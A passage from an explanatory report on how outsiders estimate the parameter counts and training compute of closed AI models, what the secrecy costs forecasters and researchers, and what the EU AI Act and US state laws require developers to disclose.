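| Factual recall (Li, revised) | Closed models learn facts and refuse questions much as open ones do | Median factor of 1.48 on open models, with a 90% band of 3.2 either way |
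| Memorized books (Nikolić) | All models saw the same famous texts about equally often | Within a factor of 2 for dense open models; minimums at 11% to 86% of true size for mixture-of-experts models |
| Probabilities and timing (Ellis and colleagues) | A conventional design on familiar hardware | About 53% for open models of 3B or more if the width is known, 65% if not |

The errors in the last three rows were all measured on open-weight models, and there are good reasons to expect larger errors on closed ones. The most obvious is that the methods were tested on few very large models. Ellis and colleagues tested nothing above 30B parameters, and Nikolić's largest dense model has 405B. Li had very few open models of 1T or more, and warns in the revised paper that the real uncertainty at that size is wider than the stated band.

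Closed developers may also train their models differently. A company worried about copyright could train a model not to recite famous books, which would make it look too small by Nikolić's method. One commenter on LessWrong expected developers to stop training on obscure trivia because customers don't value it much, which would make models look too small on Li's test as well. If a service looked up answers without saying so, its model would look too large on that test. Li doubts this is happening, since no model does well on the hardest questions.

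Grok is one of the few cases where an estimate can be compared with a developer's own figure. Li's first version gave estimates of 2.1T parameters for Grok 3 and 3.2T for Grok 4, not far from the 3T that Musk's remarks implied for both. But Musk's figure is in doubt, and Li's range for Grok 3, 715B to 6.3T, was wide enough to include almost any plausible size.

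## What does the secrecy cost forecasters, regulators and researchers?

Forecasters lose fairly little when developers hide model size, because their projections are based mostly on training compute, which they can't calculate from a parameter count alone. Researchers lose more, since they often can't tell whether a closed model is cheap because it is small or because its developer accepts a thin margin. EU regulators can now demand the exact figure, but they have to keep it confidential.

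### From model size to training compute

For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule from the GPT-3 paper applies to the active parameters only:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The leaked figures for GPT-4, 277B active parameters and 13T tokens, give an estimated training compute of about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who had heard only the better-known total of about 1.8T parameters would get 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 6.6 times too high.

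According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess the risks and report serious incidents. Both results for GPT-4 exceed the threshold, so the mistake wouldn't change its legal status, but it could change the status of a model with a smaller training run. If OpenAI had trained the same model on 2 trillion tokens, the correct figure would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold, while the total parameter count would give 2.2 × 10²⁵, more than double the threshold.

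The formula can also give too low an estimate. In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards. Suppose a developer uses a model to generate ten tokens for every one it keeps, then trains a model of the same size on the kept tokens. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, so each kept token takes 20 operations per parameter to produce and six to train on. The formula includes only six of those 26 operations, so an outsider who knew both the model's size and the number of training tokens would still underestimate the compute by a factor of more than four.

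### Estimating compute without the parameter count

The research group Epoch AI keeps the main public database of training compute. Its *Estimation* describes two other ways to estimate a model's compute when the developer gives neither a figure nor enough detail to count the operations.

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on chips capable of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% of top speed, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%, so a wrong guess about that share adds little error. But for closed models, outsiders usually have to guess the number of chips and the training time too.

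Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute this way at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, very close to the result from the leaked parameter count. But the hardware details come from secondhand reporting, possibly from the same leak, so the match is only weak confirmation.

The other way to estimate a closed model's training compute is from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the closed model's score on each curve and takes the median. This method gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus. When Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could mean that Claude 3 Opus used only 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. As further support for its figure, Epoch AI notes that the model's compute is known to be similar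 to GPT-4's, though GPT-4's is also an estimate.

Epoch AI gives each record in its database one of three confidence levels, and expects the true value to lie within the stated range 90% of the time:

| Level | Range in either direction | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | The developer reported the figures, or enough detail to calculate them |
| Likely | 10 times | An important technical detail is missing |
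| Speculative | About 30 times | Training time and hardware are mostly guesses |

The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, with a range that, taken literally, runs from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range is probably too wide for a model that people have studied so much, but it shows how little is publicly known. The Commission, by comparison, expects developers to estimate their own training compute to within 30%.

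In about mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. It rated nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight models had no compute figure, all of them from OpenAI or Google. Two of the nine high-precision estimates were for Grok-2 and Grok-3, which Epoch AI based on training time, hardware and statements from xAI and Musk, without needing a parameter count.

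### Which missing figure matters more to forecasts?

Training compute matters more than parameter count. The Commission's guidelines give the training compute of several small, unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The second is less than a sixth of the size but took nearly twice the compute, so a forecaster who knew only the sizes would have ranked their compute in the wrong order.

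Forecasts hardly use parameter counts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of large models from six inputs, none of which is model size. They include how much developers invest in the largest training run, how fast chips improve and how many models come out each year. The median projection is 235 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

Even missing compute figures make little difference to that projection. Epoch AI knew the training compute of only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023. It calculated that including the rest would raise the projected number of notable models released in 2030 from 140 to 155. Its projections for models above 10²⁶ FLOP vary much more, from 61 in the low scenario to 528 in the high one.

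Forecasting what future models will be able to do is harder than counting them, because it requires a trend relating compute to performance, and the missing data are the data forecasters most need. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. Estimates derived from benchmark scores can't fill these gaps because they already assume the relationship that the trend is supposed to measure, and Epoch AI tells users to exclude them.

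In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 86 that might exceed that threshold, and they sensibly asked developers to report compute. If a company would publish only one number, forecasters should want it to be compute.

### Is size still a guide to capability?

Sam Altman's complaint in April 2023 that people focused far too much on parameter counts looks more reasonable now than it did then. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* summarizes Epoch AI's reasons for thinking that models shrank after GPT-4. Developers had found ways to improve performance without adding parameters. They were training smaller models on more text, using large models to train small ones (distillation), and letting models do more computing during use, for example by working through a problem at length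 before answering.

The argument is mostly right about capability, but it applies nearly as well to training compute. When a developer distills a small model from a large one, the Commission's guidelines let it leave out the compute used for the large model, so the small model's official figure can be low for what it can do. Epoch AI doesn't apply its benchmark method to models like o1, because extra computing at the time of use may change how scores relate to training compute. Denain also found that newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute. If a loose connection to capability were a good reason to withhold a number, it would justify withholding training compute too, which few outsiders would accept.

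Developers are still interested in size. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, June 2026) describes Chinese companies moving to ever larger models while still competing hard on price. Size also still predicts factual recall among open-weight models. It seems to be a poor way to compare two companies' models, but still one of the main things a company decides when it builds one.

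### What the count still tells outsiders

A model's parameter count is most useful for estimating cost. If the leaked count of 1.83 trillion is right, storing GPT-4's parameters at one byte each would take 23 of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 chips and leave almost no memory for users' text.

Researchers can estimate a model's energy use from its active parameter count. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second and draws 700 watts, or nearly 1,400 watts with Epoch AI's allowances for the rest of the server and the building. If the chip runs at 10% of its top speed while generating text, a model with 277B active parameters would use about 1.1 watt-hours for a 500-token answer. At 30% of top speed, it would use 0.36 watt-hours. Using the total parameter count instead, at 10% of top speed, would give about 7 watt-hours. Outsiders can't make this estimate without the active count, and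 they also need to know how efficiently the company runs its chips.

Claims about efficiency are harder to check without parameter counts. A smaller model could explain why GPT-4o was so much cheaper than GPT-4, but so could better chips or a lower profit margin. If models of the same quality are getting smaller, more companies will soon be able to run them, whereas a developer that cut prices by accepting less profit can quickly raise them again.

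Customers sometimes suspect that a provider has quietly replaced a model with a smaller one. A published parameter count would be of limited help, because it describes the model the developer trained and doesn't prove which model is running on the server. Customers can look for a change without knowing the size by putting the same questions to the service every week, but a change is difficult to interpret. A sudden drop in scores can come from more frequent refusals, as with Claude Sonnet 4 on Li's recall test, rather than a smaller model. Published sizes for both the old model and the suspected replacement would at least let customers check whether a change in speed was plausible given the difference in size.

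For independent researchers, the main problem is that they can't include the leading models in any study of what changes with scale. Anyone with an account could repeat Brown and colleagues' experiment with machine-written news on today's closed models, but they couldn't plot the results against parameter count. Researchers can and often do use open-weight models instead, but then they aren't studying the systems that most people use.

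### Telling the authorities instead of the public

The AI Act's recitals treat a billion parameters, together with large-scale training, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, and the number of parameters is the first criterion listed in the Act's Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*.

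Two other annexes require developers to disclose parameter counts. Annex XI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, includes "the architecture and number of parameters" in the technical file that developers must keep for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex XII* uses the same words in its list of what developers must give downstream providers, the companies that build products on their models. Neither annex requires publication, though developers must publish a summary of their training data.

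Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose *Model Documentation Form* is more specific about who gets what:

| Information | AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body) | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Active parameters | No field | No field | No field |
| Training data, for example in tokens | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
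| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Compute for a sample task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

Downstream providers should get the information in their column without asking, but the authorities get theirs only if the AI Office requests it for a stated purpose. The authorities must also protect trade secrets.

The form's top range, "more than 1T", is very little help to a company building on a leading model. All of Li's and the LessWrong critics' point estimates for GPT-5.5, from 1.5T to 10.4T, fall within it, so the official answer would be less precise than the estimates. Reporting a range is also hard to reconcile with Annex XII, which uses the word "number" and doesn't mention ranges.

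At least one legal rule includes an alternative test because of the secrecy. A company that modifies someone else's model can take on the developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Many companies can't know the original figure, so the GPAI guidelines include fallback thresholds for them, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

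California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing one, a developer must publish a report covering details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but the law doesn't require a parameter count. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, focuses on safety plans and incident reports and doesn't appear to require the model's size either.

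### Enforcement in late 2026

The EU's duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025, including GPT-4, have until August 2027 to comply.

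The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, takes them as a sign that the Office expects the required documentation, which includes the parameter count, to be ready. Dozens of companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Model size isn't on that list and was probably not a priority, since the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and several labs had just had serious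 security incidents.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about those incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, including those about compute.

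A parameter count would help officials check a developer's reported training compute, but the form requires the total count, and the calculation needs the active count, the number of parameters used for each token. If OpenAI entered the leaked figures for GPT-4, multiplying six by the total parameters and the training tokens would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the reported training compute would be 2.2 × 10²⁵. An official could recover the active count from the computation reported for the sample task. If the task were writing 100,000 tokens, that entry would be about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, and dividing it by two and by the number of tokens gives 277B. But the developer supplies that entry too, so the calculation can show only whether its figures are consistent with each other. To check whether they are true, the AI Office would need training records or access to the model.
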